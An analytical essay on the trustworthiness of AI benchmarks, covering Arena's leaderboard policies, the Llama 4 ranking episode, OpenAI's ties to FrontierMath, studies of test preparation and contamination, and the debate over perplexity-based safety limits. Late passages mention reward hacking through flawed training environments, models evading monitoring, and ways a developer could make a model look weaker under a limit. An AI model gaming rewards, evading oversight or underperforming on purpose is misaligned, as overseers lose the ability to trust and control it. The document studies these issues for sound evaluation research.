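In May 2025, LMArena introduced a policy of labeling a model "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label stayed until the model had 2,000 new votes. The ten-variant threshold was generous, since testing ten equally good variants gives a developer 77% of the expected gain from testing 27. The company also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the public leaderboard.

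Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, is stricter in two ways. Any score based on pre-release votes is now preliminary until enough new votes arrive, however many variants the developer tested. Developers that launch a model on Arena before its general release must also confirm in writing that the Arena and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Another version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, limits the leaderboard to models that their own developers offer worldwide.

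Developers are still allowed to test several variants and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and capping the number of simultaneous tests, for example at three, but the 2026 policy includes neither rule. It also omits the earlier promise to release all the votes, and Arena now says it releases "a fraction" of its data.

### Llama 4

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked near the top of Arena's leaderboard, but it wasn't the model that Meta released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of that model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

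In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Suppose one version of a model scores 80% in coding and 60% in mathematics, and another scores the reverse. A table that lists 80% for both would combine the best scores of two versions, although neither version scores 80% in both subjects.

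Branford and Kraft, who quote the interview, treat it as an admission of manipulation. LeCun's remark doesn't identify the models or benchmarks, so it can't be used to correct any particular score. Combined with Arena's statement, though, it is good evidence of distortion. People who downloaded Llama 4 after seeing the ranking got a different model from the one ranked. The word "Experimental" in the ranked model's name hinted at this but was hardly an adequate warning.

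### What OpenAI could see in FrontierMath

Most of FrontierMath's problems are secret, which should make it harder to game than a public test. Our World in Data notes that only 12 are publicly available. But OpenAI, one of the developers ranked on the test, paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions and owns them. OpenAI also has access to the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. The secrecy therefore protects much less against gaming by OpenAI than by other developers.

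Epoch AI published its paper on the benchmark in November 2024, but first acknowledged OpenAI's support in a version dated 20 December, according to a summary by Effective Altruism Forum user bruce. The same day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on the benchmark. In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't been told about OpenAI's role, so they couldn't consider it when deciding whether to take part. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure.

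Besiroglu also said there was a verbal agreement not to use the problems for training. One reader, in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, urged Epoch AI to get this in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI staff said the company had not used the problems to guide the development of o3. That assurance matters because, even without training on the problems, a developer could use them to choose between versions of a model, which would inflate the model's score in the same way as private testing on Arena.

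Epoch AI was still preparing the holdout set when OpenAI announced o3's score, so it couldn't yet use it to check the result. Even a finished set of 50 questions can detect only a large advantage. If a model's true score is 25% on both the holdout and the other 250 questions, the standard error of the difference between its two results is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{50}+\frac{0.25\times0.75}{250}}\approx 0.067$$

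A gap of less than about 13 percentage points could therefore easily be chance.

OpenAI had an interest in a high score and an opportunity to improve it, but neither is evidence that it did so. Branford and Kraft go too far in writing that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". A secret arrangement is a good reason to trust a score less until someone else checks it, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong.

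### Who pays for the tests of 2026

Most prominent tests now have some financial link to the companies they rank. Anyone who runs a test could in principle falsify its results, so the last column includes an opportunity only where a specific arrangement gives an interested party an advantage.

| Test | Who makes or runs it | Link to the developers it ranks | Strongest claim the evidence supports |
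|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Arena, a company with venture funding | Sells evaluations to developers | Distortion, by Meta |
| Design Arena | A company with about ten employees | Sells private evaluations to developers | Interest |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis, an evaluation company | Sells data subscriptions and private benchmarking to companies | Interest |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data vendor | Scale AI sells training data to developers, and Meta invested in it in 2025 | Interest |
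| SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI | The same | Interest |
| GDPx | SemiAnalysis and 14 data partners | The partners can use the test to advertise their data | Interest |
| FrontierCode | Cognition | Cognition sells a rival model and keeps the tasks private | Opportunity |
| BrowseComp and GDPval | OpenAI | OpenAI wrote tests on which it reports its own scores | Opportunity |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, a research institute | OpenAI paid for the questions and can see most of the answers | Opportunity |

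Some of these interests favour low scores. A data vendor may prefer a test that models fail, because failures suggest that the models need more training data, which the vendor sells. The market research firm Sacra reports in *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* that two vendors, Surge AI and Mercor, use public benchmarks to help sell their other products. In *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Sacra estimates that Mercor had annualised revenue of $2 billion in June 2026 and that Scale AI has had $1.5 billion. For companies of this size, a few new customers could easily cover the cost of a benchmark.

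Arena sells services to the companies on its leaderboard, so its finances are a better test of whether an evaluator can stay neutral. It began charging developers and other businesses for detailed analysis of their models in September 2025. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), annualised revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so this income could fall quickly if a few left. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use Arena's evaluations.

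Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena now has much more to lose if a large developer stops doing business with it.

Arena would lose a great deal if people stopped trusting its rankings. Developers cite those rankings when they launch models because readers believe them, and Arena has promised to remain "neutral, open, community-driven". Anonymous voting also makes it harder to favour a customer. But credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose debt they rate, also had reputations to protect before 2008, and they still gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. No such failure has come to light at Arena, and none of the evidence shows that paying for its services raises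 a model's score.

Finding money with no such ties is difficult. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before reaching its agreement with OpenAI. Yupp, which had also let the public compare models, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that how to raise scores is much clearer to developers than how to create meaningful tests of the best models is to anyone. AI developers need such tests and can afford them, so they are the obvious customers. According to Sacra, Design Arena's customers can buy benchmarking for the day they launch a model.

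## Do the scores developers advertise run ahead of their other scores?

Developers can inflate their Arena scores by picking the best of many private variants, but Arena is only one leaderboard. If commercial pressure distorts scores more widely, models should do better on the tests their developers advertise than their other results would predict. Checking this requires estimating what each model would have scored without the pressure, which researchers have tried to do in several ways.

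### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

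$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The steeper the benchmark's slope, the faster scores rise with capability. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty to 0 and the slope to 1 for WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests common sense by asking which of two things a sentence refers to.

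On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. Their predicted WinoGrande scores are

$$\sigma(1.60)\approx 83\%,\qquad \sigma(2.65)\approx 93\%$$

On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 should score about 3% and GPT-5 about 65%. If GPT-5 scored 75%, it would be ten points above the prediction, as if its capability were 0.12 units higher on this test than elsewhere.

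On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains an average of 81% of the variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Anthropic may have trained its models for a famous coding test, or it may have worked harder on coding in general because its customers want it. Either could produce these scores, so comparisons of this kind provide only limited evidence of gaming.

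### Reported and unreported benchmarks

Ho and colleagues also used the formula to look for gaming directly. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, had ever published a score on it. The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks created since 2024 to make the groups more alike. That left nine reported benchmarks, among them SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, which they compared with the ten unreported ones with the most scores.

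They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group of benchmarks. To put the two estimates on a common scale, they included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, and repeated this with different anchors. (They report 20 anchors, although the two groups add up to 19 benchmarks.) On average, models came out 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues equate this to a sixth of a year of progress, but at their own main estimate of 0.55 units a year, it is over a fifth of a year.

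Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. For each anchor, Ho and colleagues split the other benchmarks at random 100 times and measured the gap between the halves. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so random splits produced a gap at least as large as the real one about a fifth of the time. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report scores strategically.

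However, the test could have missed a sizeable effect. Although there are 1,324 scores, the comparison depends on just 19 benchmarks, so luck in which ones land in each group matters a lot. If the random gaps follow a bell curve, the measured gap would have needed to reach roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units to be significant at the usual 5% level. For comparison, the ten most capable models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of each other. Even the measured gap of 0.12 units would raise GPT-5's score by ten points on the imaginary benchmark above.

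By the same rough calculation, an average gap of much more than 0.4 units would be hard to reconcile with these results. Capability rose by 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so extra inflation on reported benchmarks probably explains less than half of that rise.

The definition of "optimized-for" is crude, which probably hides part of any effect. A test that one company mentioned once in a video counts the same as one that regularly appears in release reports. A Claude model's score counts as "optimized-for" even if only Mistral ever reported the test. Ho and colleagues also left out the many agent set-ups that people had built for SWE-bench Verified, where one would expect the most optimisation. That was sensible for their main purpose, estimating general capability, but it makes gaming harder to detect.

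Developers may also train for tests in both groups. Practice on programming tasks should help a model on unreported coding benchmarks as well as reported ones. The comparison can detect only the additional benefit on reported tests, so the lack of a significant gap does not disprove gaming. A significant gap would not have proved it either, because companies tend to report tests in fields they care about, and their models may really be better in those fields.

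Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers the study examines, paid for it and employs two of its five authors, so the company had an interest in finding no gaming. The other three authors work at Epoch AI, which published the code, so a sceptic can rerun the analysis with a stricter definition. The weaknesses above are a better reason for caution than the funding.

### Giving every model the same preparation

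Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, look for the effects of preparing models for a test instead of comparing famous tests with obscure ones. They distinguish training on a benchmark's own items, which researchers agree is wrong, from training on the kind of task the benchmark contains, which they consider acceptable, or at least unavoidable. A developer might do the second by adding exam-style questions to its training text, or by trying several mixtures of data and keeping the one that gives the best benchmark scores.

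They tested 56 base models, which are trained to predict text but not separately trained as assistants. They split the models into older and newer groups at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention such practices. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones did much better on MMLU and on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

The team then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the difference between them almost disappeared.

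| Test | Newer models' lead, in points | Difference after the same extra training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, with the answers listed | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, with the answers listed | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows help rule out memorised answers as the main cause. ARC Challenge contains school-level questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense. Evaluators usually run both without listing the possible answers for the model. Instead, they calculate the probability the model gives each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice. Neither test showed a significant difference between newer and older models when run this way. The newer models scored higher only when the researchers listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. When the researchers ran MMLU without the list,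 the gap there also fell to less than a point. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests.

Whether the newer scores are misleading depends on what they are used to claim. The newer models really could solve more school mathematics problems as released, and a customer with such problems had good reason to prefer them. But a reader who took MMLU as a test of knowledge would have been wrong to see the higher scores as a large gain in knowledge. The results also undermine the claim that the newer models' developers had found a much better way to turn computing power into capability.

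Preparation can change which company's models look best. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Meta's Llama 2 models for the same amount of computing power, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After it, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare such preparation to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

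Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and compared the rankings before and after. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks on average ordered roughly 76% of model pairs the same way before training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, which one might expect to agree anyway, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

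Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from how well developers had prepared each model for each test. Ho and colleagues looked for a different effect and averaged over all models, so if one developer prepares for coding tests and another for mathematics, the advantages can partly cancel out. Those advantages would still affect any release report that compares the two developers on a coding test.

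Equal training also removes differences that some readers care about. A doctor who will use a model without training it further is better off with one that already has a lot of medical training, even if a rival could catch up with the same training. These experiments also used fairly small, downloadable models, with up to 70 billion parameters in the earlier study and 14 billion in the later one. Some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their commercial models, so nobody has shown how equal training would change the tables in the release reports of late 2026.

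### Writing new questions for old tests

A model that has over-prepared for one benchmark should do worse on new questions of the same kind. Recht and colleagues had applied this idea to photographs. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI applied it to GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). The company had human annotators write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model.

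The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones, so the new set may have been slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

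Some models lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems. Almost all of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse, whatever their size. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models improved. Several little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard did substantially worse, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a case of Goodhart's law. A high place on a public leaderboard is one of the few ways an unknown developer can attract attention, so these models' results are some of the more direct evidence that pressure affects scores.

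The leading models' good results are less conclusive. Top models already scored over 95% on GSM8K, so a model could have memorised many of its problems and still shown almost no drop, because it could also solve the new ones. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation over greater care with training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept test problems out of the training data for that model alone.

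Contamination explains only part of the pattern. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems, a sign that the problems were in their training data, tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but showed little sign of having been trained on the problems themselves. Its developers may have trained it on material that resembled GSM8K, or on feedback that revealed how to solve GSM8K's problems. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their training data included a few of the problems. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems, so it had evidently learned some arithmetic as well.

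More recent work finds similar effects on harder tests. *VeRA* (2026) generated fresh versions of existing problems and tested 16 models on both versions. It found that models were familiar with specific problems from the AIME mathematics contest, the test that developers named most often in their 2025 announcements. On a much less widely used benchmark of similar difficulty, the average score fell by only 1.04 points. This makes the result more convincing, because fresh versions that were simply harder should have lowered scores on both tests.

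*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated an experiment that slightly changed the instructions or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding test that OpenAI highlighted when it launched GPT-5.6. Scores fell by 13.3 and 15.8 points. With so few tasks, the exact size of each drop is uncertain, and a small change can make a task harder even for a model that has never seen the original. The paper's clearer evidence of contamination is that some base models could write out complete benchmark questions and official answers that weren't in their input.

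These drops are consistent with the small average gap that Ho and colleagues found. Preparation can add several points to a score, and over ten for some models, without making every reported score higher than every unreported one. A narrow lead over a rival on a famous test may therefore reflect preparation, but preparation is unlikely to explain the whole difference in scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

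The evidence is weaker on motive. People discuss the AIME problems all over the internet, so a company that never advertised its AIME score would probably still collect many of them in its training data. To separate the effect of commercial pressure from that of popularity, researchers would have to compare tests that are equally well known online but that developers report to different degrees, and none of these studies did that.

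### What outsiders can check

The most direct test would compare a developer's published score with an outsider's score for the same model, on the same benchmark, with the same settings. This is rarely possible, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues collected. They also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one piece of information needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length.

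Developers' own results were the worst documented. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same thing, the developers' records contained none of the settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents the collection didn't capture, but a reader who finds that two scores differ usually can't tell why.

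Google's paper reported that an early Gemini model scored 71.8% on MMLU, but outside researchers measured 65.2%, even though both gave the model five worked examples before each question. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites the gap as a reason for concern about selective reporting. A higher score from Google is what one would expect if developers choose favourable settings, but one case can't show that they usually do.

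Outsiders can't measure contamination directly either, because they don't have the training data. According to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025), most developers publish no figures on how much of a test their model saw in training. New questions avoid this problem, but someone has to write them, check that they are as hard as the originals and keep them secret. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Scale AI had to send its secret problems to the companies that run the models and trust those companies not to train on the problems.

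Models can also change after their developers publish the scores. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues tested leading models daily on about 100 everyday tasks in the second half of August 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 frequently swapped places at the top. In a trial run in July, Sol's results seemed to get worse within days, possibly because OpenAI had changed the model. So if an outsider retests a model months after its launch and gets a lower score, the developer may have exaggerated the original score, or the model may have changed since.

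## Would perplexity be a sound shared measure for limits on AI?

Developers have mostly used benchmark scores to advertise their models. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to decide when developers should stop and wait. Such a limit would reverse the usual incentive, because a company that wanted to keep going would benefit if its model appeared worse than it was.

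### How perplexity works

A language model processes text as tokens and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that might come next. To measure perplexity, a tester takes text the model hasn't seen and records the probability $p_i$ that it gave to each of the $N$ tokens that actually came next. The perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If a model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a random choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the quantity inside the large brackets, which they call log-perplexity or loss. In this example it is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

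Testers usually measure the loss of a base model, which has been pretrained on huge collections of text. Reinforcement learning comes after this measurement and rewards the model for doing well on tasks such as writing working code.

A model's perplexity depends on the text used to measure it. Code is more predictable than conversation, and a model trained heavily on one programming language will score better on a sample of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models trained on different collections of text. They used ten benchmarks because they considered it obvious that loss on one fixed dataset would not be a fair comparison. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) found that the score also depends on the length of the input and how a long text is divided into passages.

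Companies also split text into tokens differently, which changes perplexity. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character file equally well, so that the negative logs of the probabilities they assign add up to 225 for each. One splits the file into 250 tokens, so its loss is 0.9 and its perplexity is 2.46. The other splits it into 200 longer tokens, so its loss is 1.125 and its perplexity is 3.08. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both models the same score, 0.225.

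### OpenAI's proposal and its data

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a certain milestone.

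Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the statement "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

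Pachocki supported the proposal with the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, data that companies seldom publish. OpenAI measured the losses on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, equivalent to a perplexity of 2.7. Models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR with Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times. Models would reach a limit set 0.1 below the best current model's loss in under eight months at the new rate, compared with four and a half years at the old rate.

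Some of this acceleration may be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that newer models may do better on OpenAI's sample because developers now train them on more code. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that the published losses don't correct for this. That change came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which makes a fault specific to OpenAI's data less likely.

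Perplexity has advantages over most benchmarks. It doesn't depend on an answer key that could contain errors or a grader that a model could fool, and scores are still improving when many benchmarks are saturated. OpenAI had tracked it privately since at least 2019, long before it had any use in publicity, which suggests that the company found it informative. Many published benchmarks lack similar evidence that developers rely on them.

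### Models with equal losses can differ greatly

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it because it does not account for reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress.

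The table gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. The last column is Anthropic's internal capability index, on which higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

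Anthropic is a party to the negotiation and built the index, so an outside check is useful. Epoch AI's public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. On it, o3 scores 147, close to Anthropic's figure, and GPT-5.2 Pro, released eight months later, scores 155. Yet loss changed little across OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

These indexes have the same weaknesses as the benchmarks they combine. Reinforcement learning on test-like tasks may have raised o3's score more than it improved the model's general ability. But that is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap, since test preparation has usually raised scores far less than a new generation of models has.

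The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling faster but neither the ECI nor METR's own index showed a matching change. On 5 December, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offered a hypothesis to explain this. Models also differ in how well they use a long written answer to work through a problem, and improving that skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from this skill and its recent ones mostly from better prediction, the index could have risen steadily throughout.

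The best outside test so far uses open-weight models, whose losses anyone can measure. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured their base models on text that appeared after their training data ended, and adjusted for differences in tokens. The next step was to fit the formula

$$\text{ECI}=a+bL+ct$$

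where $L$ is the base model's loss and $t$ is the finished model's release date. Together, loss and date explained 90% of the variation in the index. If loss were all that mattered, $c$ would be zero. In fact, models with the same loss gained 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

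The result hardly changed when Ivanov used web pages instead of code, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's choice of text. Ivanov concludes that capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result transfers to the leading closed models, which it might not. These developers weren't working under a cap, and a developer under one would presumably put more effort into everything else.

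### What a limit would have to establish

To justify a limit based on loss, we would have to show, roughly, that people can still monitor any model whose loss is above a certain number. The validity steps described earlier require evidence for each part of that inference. At a minimum, we need evidence that loss predicts the finished model's capabilities well enough and that those capabilities predict whether people can monitor it.

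The evidence for the first part is mixed. Lower loss generally goes with higher capability, but a model's loss doesn't put an upper bound on what it can do. A safety limit has to rule out dangerous models, so it needs that bound, not just an average relationship. No one can yet predict which abilities a lower loss will bring, either. In response to OpenAI's chart, which marked capabilities beside losses, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Models began solving open problems at a loss of 0.76, but that isn't enough to predict what they will be able to do at 0.70.

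One problem is that perplexity rewards well-judged confidence as well as correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that it will not always favour the more accurate model. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten, but only 0.001 the tenth time. Another gives the correct token 0.6 eight times out of ten, and 0.3 the other two times, when it ranks a wrong token higher. The first model's top choice is right 90% of the time and the second's 80%, but the second has the lower, and therefore better, perplexity (1.91 against 2.01). Such cases may matter little over a large sample of text, but they are a reason not to treat small differences in perplexity as differences in ability.

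The second part has much less evidence behind it. The 13 losses contain no information about monitoring. A model's ability to avoid monitoring may depend heavily on later training, in which it learns to act over many steps, so two models with equal losses could differ greatly in how hard they are to supervise. Kaplan would measure this ability directly, along with the finished model's overall capability and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing the share of its research that AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. These quantities are closer than perplexity to what a limit is meant to control, but they are harder to define.

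A common limit would also need a common scale. Each company measures loss on its own code. Kaplan says outsiders can therefore compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. A loss of 0.8 at Anthropic might correspond to 0.7 or 0.9 at OpenAI. Developers could solve this by measuring every base model's loss per character on the same fresh text. They would have to let an outside tester use the base models, because neither company could safely give the text to the other in advance.

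### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that perplexity is easy to game. A developer could raise the loss without weakening the finished model by changing the training method or the evaluation format. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite no matter how capable it is.

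Other methods would be harder to spot. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 80% every time, for a perplexity of 1.25. Its developer could add a step that lowers that probability to 67%, then remove the step after the test. The perplexity would rise to about 1.5, although the model would still rank the same token first. An inspector could undo this particular trick with access to the model's weights, but not with the final score alone.

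OpenAI had little reason to do any of this while collecting its data, since no limit existed. Under a limit, loss may therefore track capability less closely than it has in the past, as Goodhart's law predicts.

Kaplan's third objection is that developers would obey the limit and get their gains from reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". If a training task is flawed, the model can earn its reward without doing what the developer intended, just as an incomplete patch can pass a lenient coding test. Anthropic uses thousands of such training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The objection applies most strongly to a limit on loss alone. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements, so it can't be fairly tested until somebody specifies them.

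Some limits on AI don't require a measure of capability. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on the day of Altman and Brockman's statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. An inspector with access to the company's records could check the dates, although someone would still have to decide which models count.

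### Whom would each measure favour?

Whether a measure is valid does not depend on which company gains from it. GPT-4o and o3 would have nearly equal losses no matter who proposed the limit.

A limit on loss would favour developers that improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning and restrain those that rely on pretraining. OpenAI has recently made rapid progress in pretraining, so its proposal might restrict the method that works best for it. A limit on a general capability index would instead restrain the overall leader first. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic is now the leader. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up. If that is right, neither company has simply picked the measure on which it would reach the limit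 last.

A limit on computing power might suit Anthropic better. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations each in training, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But outsiders can only guess which company would hit a limit first, because both have unreleased models, their loss scales aren't comparable, and nobody has proposed a specific limit.

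Any shared limit would also help companies that are behind, because they could keep improving while the leaders waited. Altman and Brockman, by contrast, worry that a developer that slows down alone will lose ground. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The same coordination problem can keep developers using a poor benchmark, and it gives a cautious company a reason to accept an imperfect measure if its rivals will too.

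Competition affects which measures are available. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the losses gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Sharing more detailed evidence can do a company more competitive harm. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the redactions as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A single number such as loss is much easier to share, and developers may settle on it partly for that reason, even if the evidence they keep private would be a better guide to when they should stop.

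## Which safeguards would make shared benchmarks more trustworthy?

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their most informative evidence private, so outsiders have to judge models largely by the scores companies publish. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several safeguards that would make these scores better evidence of capability, make it harder to profit from flattering ones, or both.

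| Safeguard | Fault it addresses | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written validity argument | Claims that go beyond the test | Better measurement |
| Reporting checklist | Missing details about how a test worked | Better measurement |
| Item-level results | Faulty items hidden inside a total | Better measurement |
| Private or renewed items | Contamination and training for particular questions | Both |
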